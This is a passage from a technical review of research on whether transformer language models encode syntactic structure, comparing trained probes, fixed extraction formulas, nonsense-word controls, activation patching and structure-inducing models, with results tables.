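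The trained distance on the untrained network measures how much can be learned from the gold trees alone. Even with random parameters, different words have different hidden states, so the layer can learn which words tend to stand at the edge of a phrase. It scores 41.2 this way, slightly more than the frozen pretrained model scores without gold trees. A probe score of 41 would therefore not be evidence that XLNet had learned any syntax. The same training on the pretrained model gives 58.0 to 65.1, so pretraining adds 17 to 24 points, roughly as much as it adds with the fixed formula.

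The last row also shows how much the fixed formula misses. XLNet's parameters are the same with the formula and with the trained layer, yet recall of verb phrases rises from 26 percent with the formula to 67 percent with the layer. Training the layer on gold trees can't explain the rise alone, since it brings the untrained network only to 29 percent. The layer may have learned that English branches to the right, which would help with verb phrases, but that preference would not also raise recall of noun phrases to 82 percent. The poor recall of verb phrases in trees from frozen models is therefore probably due in part to the extractors.

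A control like this applies only to the procedure and model that researchers tested. With perturbed masking, for example, random vectors already score 29.7, so a given F1 score is weaker evidence there.

Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) used a stricter control in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*. They randomized the parameters in every layer of BERT but kept the trained vectors that represent each word before BERT processes its context. This control keeps what BERT learned about individual words and lacks only what it learned about combining them.

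Their probe consists of three linear classifiers. For each pair of neighbouring words, one predicts the label of the smallest phrase that contains both, and another predicts how much deeper or shallower that phrase is than the previous pair's. The third handles one-word phrases. Together they determine a labelled tree, which can include flat phrases. After training on 38,000 Penn sentences, the probe reached a labelled F1 of 80.4 with BERT and 51.4 with the control. Most of that 29-point difference must come from how BERT processes context.

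### Short phrases and function words

A model might match the treebank by using something simpler than phrase structure. In the table above, the frozen XLNet finds 56 percent of noun phrases and 26 percent of verb phrases. The trained layer on the untrained network finds 58 and 29 percent, although it can use little besides the words near each gap. Boundary cues, such as the fact that "the" usually opens a phrase, could therefore give nearly the same results for these two types. The frozen model does much better on adverb phrases, but Kim and colleagues traced success on those partly to a few distinctive words.

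Arps and colleagues tested how well a linear classifier could identify the type of the smallest phrase containing two words when given only one of them. It was right in 66.5 percent of cases given only the first word and 40.8 percent given only the second, compared with 84.4 percent given both.

A control task tested how much the probe could memorize. In the real task, the probe used RoBERTa's hidden states to label each word with its position in its smallest phrase and the phrase's type, and it was 90.7 percent accurate. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary had a fixed, arbitrary label, and the probe still reached about 76 percent. When the arbitrary labels belonged to pairs of words, its accuracy was only about 25 percent, compared with 84.4 percent on the real task for pairs. Memorizing individual words can therefore explain a good deal of a high score on short phrases, but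 much less of a score that depends on how two words are related.

Hidden states also carry information about neighbouring words, which a probe could use even if the states encoded no tree. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) raised this possibility in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* and examined it by having a probe identify a word's neighbours.

A model that learned from plain text which function words open a phrase has learned some grammar, and people rely on these words too. But function words mostly mark where a phrase begins. In "the critics who watched the film left early", no word marks the end of "watched the film", and finding it requires knowing that "left" belongs with "critics". Recall of long phrases that end mid-sentence would be more informative than recall of noun phrases, but published tables do not separate these long phrases from those that end with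 the sentence.

### Meaning in place of syntax

The words in a phrase are usually related in meaning as well as grammar. A model could therefore group "watched" with "film" using only the information that people watch films, without representing a verb phrase. Linguists separate grammar from meaning with sentences like Noam Chomsky's "colourless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but makes no sense.

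In 2021, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, applied the idea to trained probes that predicted dependency links between words rather than constituents. They replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in an English treebank with invented words that had suitable endings, producing sentences like "I povicated your briticists" without changing the correct trees. They trained two probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on the altered ones, using the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa and a large GPT-2.

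One probe found 15.4 percentage points fewer of the correct links, averaged over the three models. With BERT, it still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that uses each word and its position but no context. The other probe predicts how far apart two words are in the tree, and is scored by how well its predictions correlate with the true distances. BERT's lead over a baseline that doesn't use the words at all fell from 0.078 to 0.037. GPT-2 fell slightly below a baseline that links every word to the next.

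Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that the models lack syntax. The probes had learned from ordinary sentences, where meaning helps predict structure, so they might have relied on meaning even if the models also contained purely syntactic information. A fairer test would train the probe on nonsense too, but the researchers didn't have enough invented words. Some of the drop may also have occurred because the models had never encountered these words.

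Arps and colleagues dealt with both problems. They replaced words with real ones that occur elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech and the same kinds of links to other words. One sentence now began "Pierre Berry, 5,400 years old, shall join the board". They trained and tested their constituency probe on the altered text, with these labelled F1 scores:

| Words replaced | BERT | BERT with random layers | Difference |
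|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 51.4 | 29.1 |
| One third | 74.0 | 46.1 | 27.8 |
| Two thirds | 69.6 | 44.7 | 24.9 |

The score falls by almost 11 points when two-thirds of the words are replaced, but the control's score falls too, and BERT keeps 86 percent of its lead over the control. Meaning evidently helps the probe but is not its main source of information. The 11-point drop may overstate the role of meaning, because some replacements made sentences ungrammatical, as in "did rejected". Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues later added rules to keep nonsense sentences grammatical in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023).

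Arps and colleagues also report that the probe draws on different hidden-state dimensions when the text is nonsense. Only 21 percent of the top tenth of dimensions for ordinary text were also in the top tenth for the most altered text. They suggest that the probe relies more on syntax when the text is nonsense. The evidence for this is weak, because probes that used random or low-ranked dimensions did almost as well as probes that used the top-ranked ones.

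Other evidence suggests that models do not fully separate structure from meaning. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) tested whether a sentence raises the probability a model assigns to a following sentence with the same structure. Nonsense sentences such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate" tended to make later sentences more probable whether or not they shared that structure.

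All of these tests preserve word classes, and most also preserve function words. They can show that a probe doesn't depend on meaning, but not that it does more than recognize boundary cues. None of these studies used a fixed formula to compute trees from a frozen model. That experiment would be easy to run on the sentences Arps and colleagues made, keeping the layer or head chosen on ordinary text. It would be most useful for contextual distortion, which may favour spans because their meaning depends little on context.

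### Where the trees disagree with the annotators

Li and colleagues argue in *Heads-up!* that a model could have a sound analysis of English that differs from the Penn Treebank's. They add that using gold trees to choose attention heads hides any such analysis, because it selects the heads that agree most with the annotators.

The flat phrases of the Penn Treebank explain only a small part of the mismatch. A parser that only added structure inside flat phrases would find every gold constituent and reach the ceiling of 84.3. Any group added to a binary tree would cross one already there, so if the tree lacks a gold phrase, at least one of its groups must cross that phrase's boundary. XLNet's trees lack 74 percent of the verb phrases, and for each missing one they contain a group that the annotators' analysis rules out, such as "they watched".

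Li and colleagues looked for regularities by learning a grammar from the trees extracted by their ranking method, which needs no annotation. They trained a neural PCFG on the sentences with those tree shapes fixed. The trees have no labels, so the grammar had to learn its own symbols. To compare the grammar with the treebank, they matched each symbol to the gold label it most often coincided with. They did the same for a grammar learned from gold trees with the labels removed.

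| Source of the trees | F1 of the trees | Part-of-speech accuracy | Rule accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 37.1 | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| BERT-large | 38.7 | 64.0% | 22.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 42.1 | 65.7% | 27.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 37.5 | 62.4% | 25.1% |
| XLNet-base | 42.7 | 67.7% | 26.1% |
| XLNet-large | 41.1 | 65.8% | 27.3% |
| Gold trees | – | 66.1% | 46.2% |

The grammars learned word classes about equally well from extracted and gold trees. This is weak evidence about the language models, because a simpler statistical model reaches 62.7 percent on word classes without trees. The grammar rules depend much more on the shape of the trees, and for rules the extracted trees yield only about half the accuracy of gold trees.

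The 46.2 percent is the right figure to compare against, since this kind of grammar doesn't learn all the treebank's rules even from gold trees. Part of the remaining gap may come from how Li and colleagues made the gold rules binary. They split flat phrases to the right, so a grammar is marked wrong if it combines "watched" with "a film" before adding "this afternoon", even though that is a reasonable choice. They did not report what a grammar would learn from random or right-branching trees, so it is unclear how much of the 22 to 27 percent depends on the language models.

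The grammars' own trees contained short noun phrases but had frequent errors in longer constituents. They often grouped a past-tense verb with the noun phrase before it, or a preposition with the verb before it. Cao, Kitaev and Klein's constituency-test parser used a quite different method but also tended to group subjects with verbs.

Some theories, such as combinatory categorial grammar, accept a subject and verb without the object as a constituent. In "They watched and we reviewed the film", for example, "they watched" is joined to a matching unit, "we reviewed". But a model that grouped adjacent words because they often occur together would produce the same result. The grouping would count as an alternative analysis only if it were regular, appearing where such a theory allows it and not elsewhere. Rule accuracy measured against the Penn Treebank can't establish whether the grouping is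 regular in this way.

### Whether BERT has its own syntax

Wu and colleagues made the boldest claim of this kind, that BERT "has learned its own syntax" as a by-product of its training. They based it on dependency trees rather than on their constituency results. In a dependency tree, each word links to a head, the word it depends on, and the main word of the sentence is the root. Their method takes the root from the annotation and builds the tree from the impact matrix of perturbed masking.

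On 1,000 English sentences, Wu and colleagues' method found the annotated head for 41.7 percent of words. Always choosing the next word as the head gave 35.0 percent, and an untrained BERT gave 10.2. When they ignored the direction of the links, the method's lead over the next-word baseline grew from 6.7 to 12.2 points, so many of its errors were only about which of two linked words was the head. In "It closed on Sunday", for example, the method makes "on" the head of "Sunday". The annotators did the reverse, but another established annotation scheme also treats "on" as the head.

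Buder-Gröndahl repeated the experiment and examined the disagreements, which affected 58 percent of the words. Differences like the one in "on Sunday" were common, and some possessives followed a similar pattern. Most of the others had no explanation in any theory of grammar:

- In "I don't know why I chose her", the method attaches "why" to "know" and not to "chose".
- In "this will put new limits on", it attaches "new" to "put". All the main theories treat an adjective as modifying a noun.
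- In "there was a time", it attaches "a" to "was". Some linguists do treat "a" as the head of "a time", but then "time" should attach to "a", and it attaches to "was" as well.

These examples share a cause, which is that the method often attached words to the root, usually the main verb. It did so in 35 percent of the disagreements. The method disagreed with the annotators on 15 to 29 percent of subjects and objects of the root, but on 64 to 94 percent of those in embedded clauses, often because it ignored the embedded verb. A bias toward nearby words can't explain this, since the method's links are slightly longer on average than the annotators'.

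Buder-Gröndahl suggests that the main verb affects BERT's guesses about many other words because it constrains both their form and their meaning, and concludes that human grammar may be the wrong model for understanding BERT. The results more firmly support the narrower conclusion that impact is a poor measure of syntax, because a word can be useful for guessing another without being grammatically linked to it. Arps and colleagues' probe built trees from the base version of BERT with a labelled F1 of 80.4, so the model contains far more information about phrases than the impact matrix shows.

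Wu and colleagues also gave their trees to a sentiment classifier, which did at least as well with them as with an ordinary parser's trees. The trees are therefore useful for judging sentiment, but a tree that links everything to the main verb could also be useful for this without being a syntactic analysis.

### Trained probes and fixed formulas as evidence

Wu and colleagues prefer extraction without training because a probe may have learned the structure from the gold trees. A trained distance reaches 41.2 even on an untrained network, which shows that this concern is justified. Buder-Gröndahl adds that a probe's training labels come from a particular theory. A probe trained to produce Penn trees can't show that a model organizes sentences in some other way.

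Niu and colleagues defend probes by replying that a fixed formula is not neutral either, because the parsing procedure already contains assumptions about what trees look like. They also argue that researchers can separate a probe's contribution from the model's by removing the model's hidden states from the input and measuring how much the score drops (ablation).

Their own ablation shows how hard this can be in practice. They trained a neural network to write out a sentence's bracketed tree from up to three kinds of input: word vectors from a language model, part-of-speech tags, and distances computed from the gold tree. They proved that the distances alone determine the unlabelled binary tree, yet when the network was given only the distances, it got the structure exactly right for just 7.7 percent of sentences.

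With distances and tags, the network got 8.0 percent of sentences right, and adding BERT lowered this to 5.5 percent. BERT helped slightly on other measures, such as the share of outputs that were well-formed trees. Vectors from word2vec, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context, did better than BERT on several measures. Niu and colleagues conclude that BERT contains important syntactic information but not enough to reproduce syntax in full. Their results can't support the claim that BERT has too little information, because the network failed on more than 90 percent of sentences even when its input contained the answer. Trained probes, like fixed formulas, can therefore underestimate a model.

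Arps and colleagues offer better evidence that a probe extracts information from the model. If their probe had only learned the treebank, it should have produced much the same trees for every model. Two probes trained separately on RoBERTa agreed at 96.3 F1, while the trees from RoBERTa and XLNet agreed at only 81.8, so most of the difference between those two sets of trees must come from the models.

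A probe compared with an untrained control estimates how much information about the annotators' trees one can recover from a model. Extraction with a fixed formula tests whether that information is prominent enough to find without labelled data. Pretraining adds 17 to 24 points to the trained distance's score, and this gain is stronger evidence that pretraining teaches a model about constituents than any extraction score. Extraction is better for looking for an unexpected analysis, provided nobody uses gold trees to choose the settings. Neither approach shows that the model uses the information when it predicts words.

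### Assessments since 2025

Recent studies have examined which parts of a sentence a probe gets right, instead of reporting one average. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained two dependency probes on BERT-large and two autoregressive models from 2023, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They tested the probes on ordinary text and 80,000 constructed sentences.

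Accuracy fell as the distance between two linked words increased. Putting three words between a subject and its verb, as in "the mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. In sentences like "the keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to link "are" to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". Links deep inside the tree were also harder to recover, and at a depth of ten the probes did no better than distances between the raw hidden states. Overall, though, the probes were far more accurate than the raw hidden states or a word-distance baseline.

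Word predictability made almost no difference to the probes' performance. Diego-Simón and colleagues take this to suggest that the probes should perform better on nonsense than on long or deeply nested sentences. That fits the modest losses Arps and colleagues found with nonsense made of real words, although Hall Maudslay and Cotterell found larger losses with invented words.

The probes' failures on long links may come from the probes or from the models. Most links in the training data join adjacent words, so a probe learns to favour short links. The models may also represent structure in a way that a linear probe can't detect, or may represent long links poorly.

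*Derivational Probing* (2025) examines where in BERT the parts of a tree become readable. It trains a probe on a weighted average of the layers up to layer $\ell$ and records the share of correct links, $S(\ell)$. The expected layer is the average layer at which the score improves, weighted by the size of each improvement:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\big(S(\ell)-S(\ell-1)\big)}{S(L)-S(0)}$$

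If a score rises by 20 points at layer 2 and by 10 at layer 5, and otherwise stays the same, the expected layer is (2 × 20 + 5 × 10)/30 = 3. In both sizes of BERT, the links inside subjects, objects and prepositional phrases had lower expected layers than the links between the main verb and the words that depend on it directly.

The order may partly reflect distance, since links to the main verb tend to be longer. Each sentence also had only one clause, and an automatic parser produced the trees. Even so, the result suggests another reason why short phrases are easier to extract from frozen models than long ones. Most extraction methods use a single layer, and the layer that best separates noun phrases may come before the one that best represents the clause around them.

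## Whether models use the structure that parsers extract

A hidden state can contain information that never affects the model's predictions. Suppose a probe can tell from a model's hidden states that "the keys to the cabinet" is a phrase. The model may use that phrase to choose between "are" and "is" as the next word. Or it may not use the phrase at all, and either connect the verb with "keys" in some other way or just match it to the nearest noun. A probe or an extraction formula would return the same tree in all these cases.

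To find out whether structure affects a model's output, researchers can check whether models that encode more structure also have better grammar, or they can change a model's internal states and see how its predictions change.

### Probe accuracy and grammatical judgements

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian et al., 2025) compared 32 open-weight models with at most eight billion parameters. Twenty-one are autoregressive, including GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and seven are bidirectional, like RoBERTa. The other four are versions of T5, which has a bidirectional encoder and an autoregressive decoder.

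They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 test sets with 1,000 sentence pairs each. The sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical, as in "many girls insulted themselves" and "many girls insulted herself". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

The probes recover dependency trees, so the study doesn't test constituents directly. The best known of them, the structural probe, learns a matrix $B$ that makes distances between hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$ match the number of links between two words in the tree:

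$$d_{ij} \approx \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

Connecting all the words so that the total distance is as small as possible gives a tree, and the probe's score is the share of correct links. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a more constrained version of this probe and another that predicts which word each word depends on.

Models with better hidden states in general might do well on both the probes and BLiMP, even if syntax doesn't connect the two. To check this, Agarwal and colleagues trained a control probe to predict the similarity between the GloVe vectors of two words with the same part of speech. GloVe is an older set of word vectors that ignores context.

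They then tried to predict each model's BLiMP accuracy from its probe score with a straight line:

| Probe | Slope | p-value | Variation explained (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.12 | 4.9% |
| Structural, constrained | 0.127 | 0.16 | 3.5% |
| Head word | 0.000 | 1.00 | None |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model whose probe finds ten percentage points more of the links scores only about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP, and this relation is not statistically significant. For subject-verb agreement, where the link between subject and verb should matter most, the structural probe's slope was slightly negative. The relation was significant only for the choice between words like "themselves" and "herself", and only with two of the three probes. Agarwal and colleagues treat this result with caution because the control probe, which is unrelated to syntax, significantly predicted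 accuracy on irregular word forms.

They also examined single sentences from four difficult test sets. Two concerned subject-verb agreement, and two concerned filler-gap dependencies, in which a word such as "who" stands for something missing later in the sentence. For each pair, they checked whether the structural probe found the link that seemed most relevant and whether the model passed. In three of the four sets, these outcomes matched in only about 40 to 60 percent of cases for most models. If the probe is right with probability $a$ and the model with probability $b$, and the two are unrelated, they match with probability

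$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

The match expected by chance is exactly one-half whenever either of them is right half the time. On test sets this hard, the observed match is therefore close to chance.

Probe accuracy is evidently a poor measure of a model's grammatical ability. Agarwal and colleagues changed nothing inside the models, so their result doesn't show that the models ignore syntactic information. All 32 models may encode enough structure for BLiMP's templated sentences, so that a more accurate tree would not help further. Probe accuracy is probably a poor measure for constituents too, because the two kinds of tree share much of their information, but testing this directly would require constituency F1 as the predictor.

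### Models that have to use a tree

In a structure-inducing language model, the tree affects the output by design. One part of the model builds a tree for each sentence, without ever seeing a gold tree, and the rest of the model works with the result. In *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer compare three such models:

- StructFormer estimates a syntactic distance for every gap and a height for every word. It converts these into probabilities that one word depends on another, which limit how much attention words can give each other.
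- UDGN, the Unsupervised Dependency Graph Network, also uses dependency links to control attention, but predicts them with an LSTM.
- GPST, the Generative Pretrained Structured Transformer, builds a binary constituency tree. As it generates text, it repeatedly chooses between producing another word and joining the last two constituents into a larger one.

Each model was trained three times on about 100 million tokens of English, with a different random seed each time. Within a run, the trees stabilized fairly early. After 50,000 training steps, GPST's trees from one checkpoint to the next agreed at 87 F1 or more. But the trees differed between runs, so training on the same text did not lead a model to one particular analysis of English. Trees from the three GPST runs scored 16, 30 and 40 against left-branching trees, and the three StructFormer runs linked a word to the one before it in 48,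 39 and 32 percent of cases.

The next table compares the trees with those of automatic parsers and gives BLiMP accuracy for the best run of each model. The figures for links and for constituents are on different scales.

| Model | Match with the parser's trees | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| StructFormer | 14–26% of links | 73.5 |
| UDGN | About 20% of links | 69.8 |
| GPST | F1 of about 41 | 72.4 |
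| Ordinary transformer | No tree | 76.3 |

In English, the model with better trees did not score higher on grammar overall. Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer judge GPST's trees reasonably similar to the parser's and StructFormer's dissimilar, but StructFormer scores a point higher than GPST on the grammar benchmark BLiMP, and the ordinary transformer scores higher than both. GPST beats the transformer by two points on subject-verb agreement but trails it by 21 points on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out a repeated noun.

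The results were different for an artificial language of nested brackets, in which the correct tree is always known. Some brackets can pair with more than one type of partner, much as "fish" can be singular or plural. Arps and his co-authors tested whether the models scored well-formed sequences higher than damaged ones when the sequences were longer than any in training. GPST was the most accurate, and its accuracy fell least when the damaged brackets were far apart. Its trees contained 56 to 65 percent of the correct constituents. StructFormer found no more than a tenth of the correct links and did only slightly better on the test than an ordinary transformer.

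The difference probably arises because a bracket language has only nesting to learn, whereas nearby words are often enough to choose the right sentence in an English pair. The three architectures also differ in much more than their trees, so the comparison cannot show that the trees caused the differences in accuracy.

### Changing a model's internal states

Activation patching provides more direct evidence. Researchers run a model on two similar sentences, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and measure what changes. If later computation does not depend on that part of the state, nothing should change.

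*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (Chen and Chin, 2026) applied this to 13 autoregressive models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Chen and Chin started from the theory in Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program that grammar builds a sentence in phases, completing one part and largely closing it off before continuing. A clause with a tensed verb, such as "he ate", forms its own phase. They reasoned that a model might represent words in the same completed phase as closer together.

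They used a structural probe to measure the distance between the subject and verb of an embedded clause:

| Embedded clause | Example | Distance from "he" or "him" to the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verb | What did she see him eat? | Baseline |
| Infinitive | What did she expect him to eat? | Longer |
| Tensed verb | What did she think he ate? | Shorter |

All 13 models showed this pattern in most of their layers, even though a standard dependency tree always puts exactly one link between the two words. The extra word "to" could explain the longer distance but not the shorter one. The differences are modest, roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on a baseline of 2 to 3.

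For the patch, Chen and Chin replaced the internal state of the main verb without changing the words of the sentence. For example, they put the state of "think" into the run on "What did she expect him to eat?". The theory predicts that this swap will move "what" and "him" apart and bring "him" and "eat" closer together, and that the reverse swap will do the opposite. All four changes went in the predicted direction in eight of the 13 models, and at least one swap produced both of its predicted changes in 11. Swapping verbs that take the same kind of clause, such as "think" and "believe", had no consistent effect.

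Some of these swaps create combinations that English doesn't allow, such as "think him to eat", which might disturb the model for other reasons. But a general disturbance should change the distances in the same direction in both swaps, so it cannot easily explain the eight models whose distances matched the prediction throughout. The state of the main verb evidently affects how these models represent the clause after it.

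The probe in Chen and Chin's study learned from dependency trees, but the study is relevant to constituents because it concerns clause boundaries, which dependency trees don't mark. The change was in the distance between hidden states, not in the words the models predicted, so the study leaves open whether the models' behaviour depends on this structure.

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, did measure predictions. They studied filler-gap dependencies in seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses and clefts. After "The man knows who the teacher liked", the sentence can end, because "who" is the object of "liked". After "The man knows that the teacher liked", an object such as "her" has to follow. Kumon and Yanaka copied the output of one component, such as an attention head, from the second sentence's run into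 the first's. For these sentences, their measure of the effect amounts to

$$\log\left(\frac{p(\text{stop})}{p(\text{her})} \cdot \frac{p^*(\text{her})}{p^*(\text{stop})}\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the next token before the patch and $p^*$ the probability after it. If the probabilities of a full stop and "her" change from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.2, the score is log 8, or about 2.1. A component with no effect scores zero.

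In Pythia 1B, which has 16 layers, the same three attention heads were important across the constructions. All three are in the middle layers and carry information from the filler to the verb. The larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models also had a shared mechanism of this kind. But for words like "any", which need a word such as "no" earlier in the sentence, the important components varied from one construction to another.

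Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the output of the three heads by factors between 0.8 and 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP. Strengthening the heads improved accuracy on filler-gap sentences or left it unchanged. Accuracy also improved on several other kinds of sentence. For subject-verb agreement, all the gains came from sentences with a distracting phrase or clause between the subject and the verb. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may help with hierarchical structure in general.

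This is the clearest evidence so far that an identifiable part of a model uses grammatical relations to choose words. But the relation between "who" and "liked" is more like a dependency than a constituent, and a model could follow it without grouping the words between them into phrases. A similar experiment could test the heads that Kim and colleagues' formulas select for parsing. If the model relies on these heads, weakening them should harm subject-verb agreement when the subject is long more than weakening other heads does.

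### Rebuilding trees from deleted words

Liu, Xiang and Ding test for constituents using only the output of a word-deletion task, in which people and language models shorten a sentence by following a single example. The published version of the study, *Active Use of Latent Tree-structured Sentence Representation* (2025), included 372 people, according to the abstract on Language Log.

On simple sentences with the same structure and word order in both languages, native Chinese speakers deleted a constituent in 93 percent of English trials and 97 percent of Chinese ones. ChatGPT did so in 87 percent of English trials but only 43 percent of Chinese ones, which is above chance but far below the human rate.

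A single example does not determine which constituent to delete. If the example removes a noun phrase after a verb, and the new sentence has "for the future" after its verb, one could delete only the noun phrase "the future" or everything after the verb. Both people and ChatGPT tended to delete the larger phrase in English and the noun phrase in Chinese. Chinese speakers changed their preference when they did the task in English.

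This ambiguity allows Liu, Xiang and Ding to rebuild whole trees, because different examples lead to different deletions from the same sentence, and a chart then combines those deletions. With ChatGPT, they rebuilt trees for 60 sentences in each language, pairing each sentence with 354 examples in English and 833 in Chinese. With people, they used 12 sentences and 100 examples for each.

The resulting trees accounted for about 80 percent of the deletions, for both people and ChatGPT. Because the chart produces a complete tree from any set of strings, the researchers also built trees from random deletions. In both languages, the trees built from actual deletions accounted for more deletions than the random ones and shared more constituents with the gold trees. They also branched to the right more in English than in Chinese, as the gold trees do, so a fixed preference for one tree shape cannot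 explain them.

It is harder to judge how close the match is in absolute terms, because the preprint plots the F1 scores without giving the numbers. The scores would not be comparable with those of other parsers anyway, since the sentences have only 4 to 15 words or Chinese characters and the gold trees were made binary.

One objection in the published peer reviews of *Active Use of Latent Tree-structured Sentence Representation* is that ChatGPT may have seen the treebank sentences, or even their trees, during training. In response, the researchers asked ChatGPT to write out the trees and compared them with the trees rebuilt from its deletions. The rebuilt trees accounted for more deletions, but this was almost guaranteed because the chart selects trees to do so. More informatively, the accuracy of ChatGPT's written tree for a sentence did not reliably predict the accuracy of the rebuilt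 one, with correlations below 0.42. ChatGPT therefore does not seem to delete words simply by recalling a written parse.

Another reviewer asked for a stronger baseline than the small network in the preprint. An untrained GPT-2 with ready-made word vectors needed about 100 training examples to delete constituents as often as ChatGPT did after one. Word meanings and positions alone therefore probably don't explain ChatGPT's result.

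Factors other than constituency also influence deletions. Both ChatGPT and people were more likely to delete only the noun phrase when the verb and preposition commonly occur together, as in "look at". For ChatGPT in Chinese, measures based on dependency links distinguished real deletions from random strings about as well as constituency did, so the Chinese results could reflect links between words as much as phrases.

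A reviewer also asked why a puzzle about sentences should count as active use of language, since people might solve it with grammar they learned at school. The objection applies to language models too. The task shows that constituents, or something closely related to them, influence what a model writes when it has to find a pattern in a sentence, but it doesn't show that they influence ordinary word prediction.

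### How common this kind of evidence is

Experiments that intervene in a model are still a small part of the research. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) systematically reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models, with 3,074 individual results. The review covers work up to July 2025, so it excludes the 2026 studies above. Interventions were used in 19 percent of the research, and the rest only observed models. Sixty-nine percent of the articles studied only English, and 58 percent of the results came from BERT and its variants.

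Most studies report that models have syntactic knowledge. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85 percent recovered syntactic information, and 79 percent of 140 studies of internal mechanisms found clear evidence of it. Graichen and colleagues note that these percentages may be inflated because positive results are easier to publish.

Across 1,557 accuracy scores from behavioural tests in 113 languages, models scored above average on parts of speech and agreement but below average on hierarchical structure. The review treats this last category separately from constituency and dependency parsing, and its authors suspect that the low result partly reflects how varied the tests in the category are. Probing studies succeeded about equally often for every kind of syntax, so they did not reveal the weaknesses found in behavioural tests.
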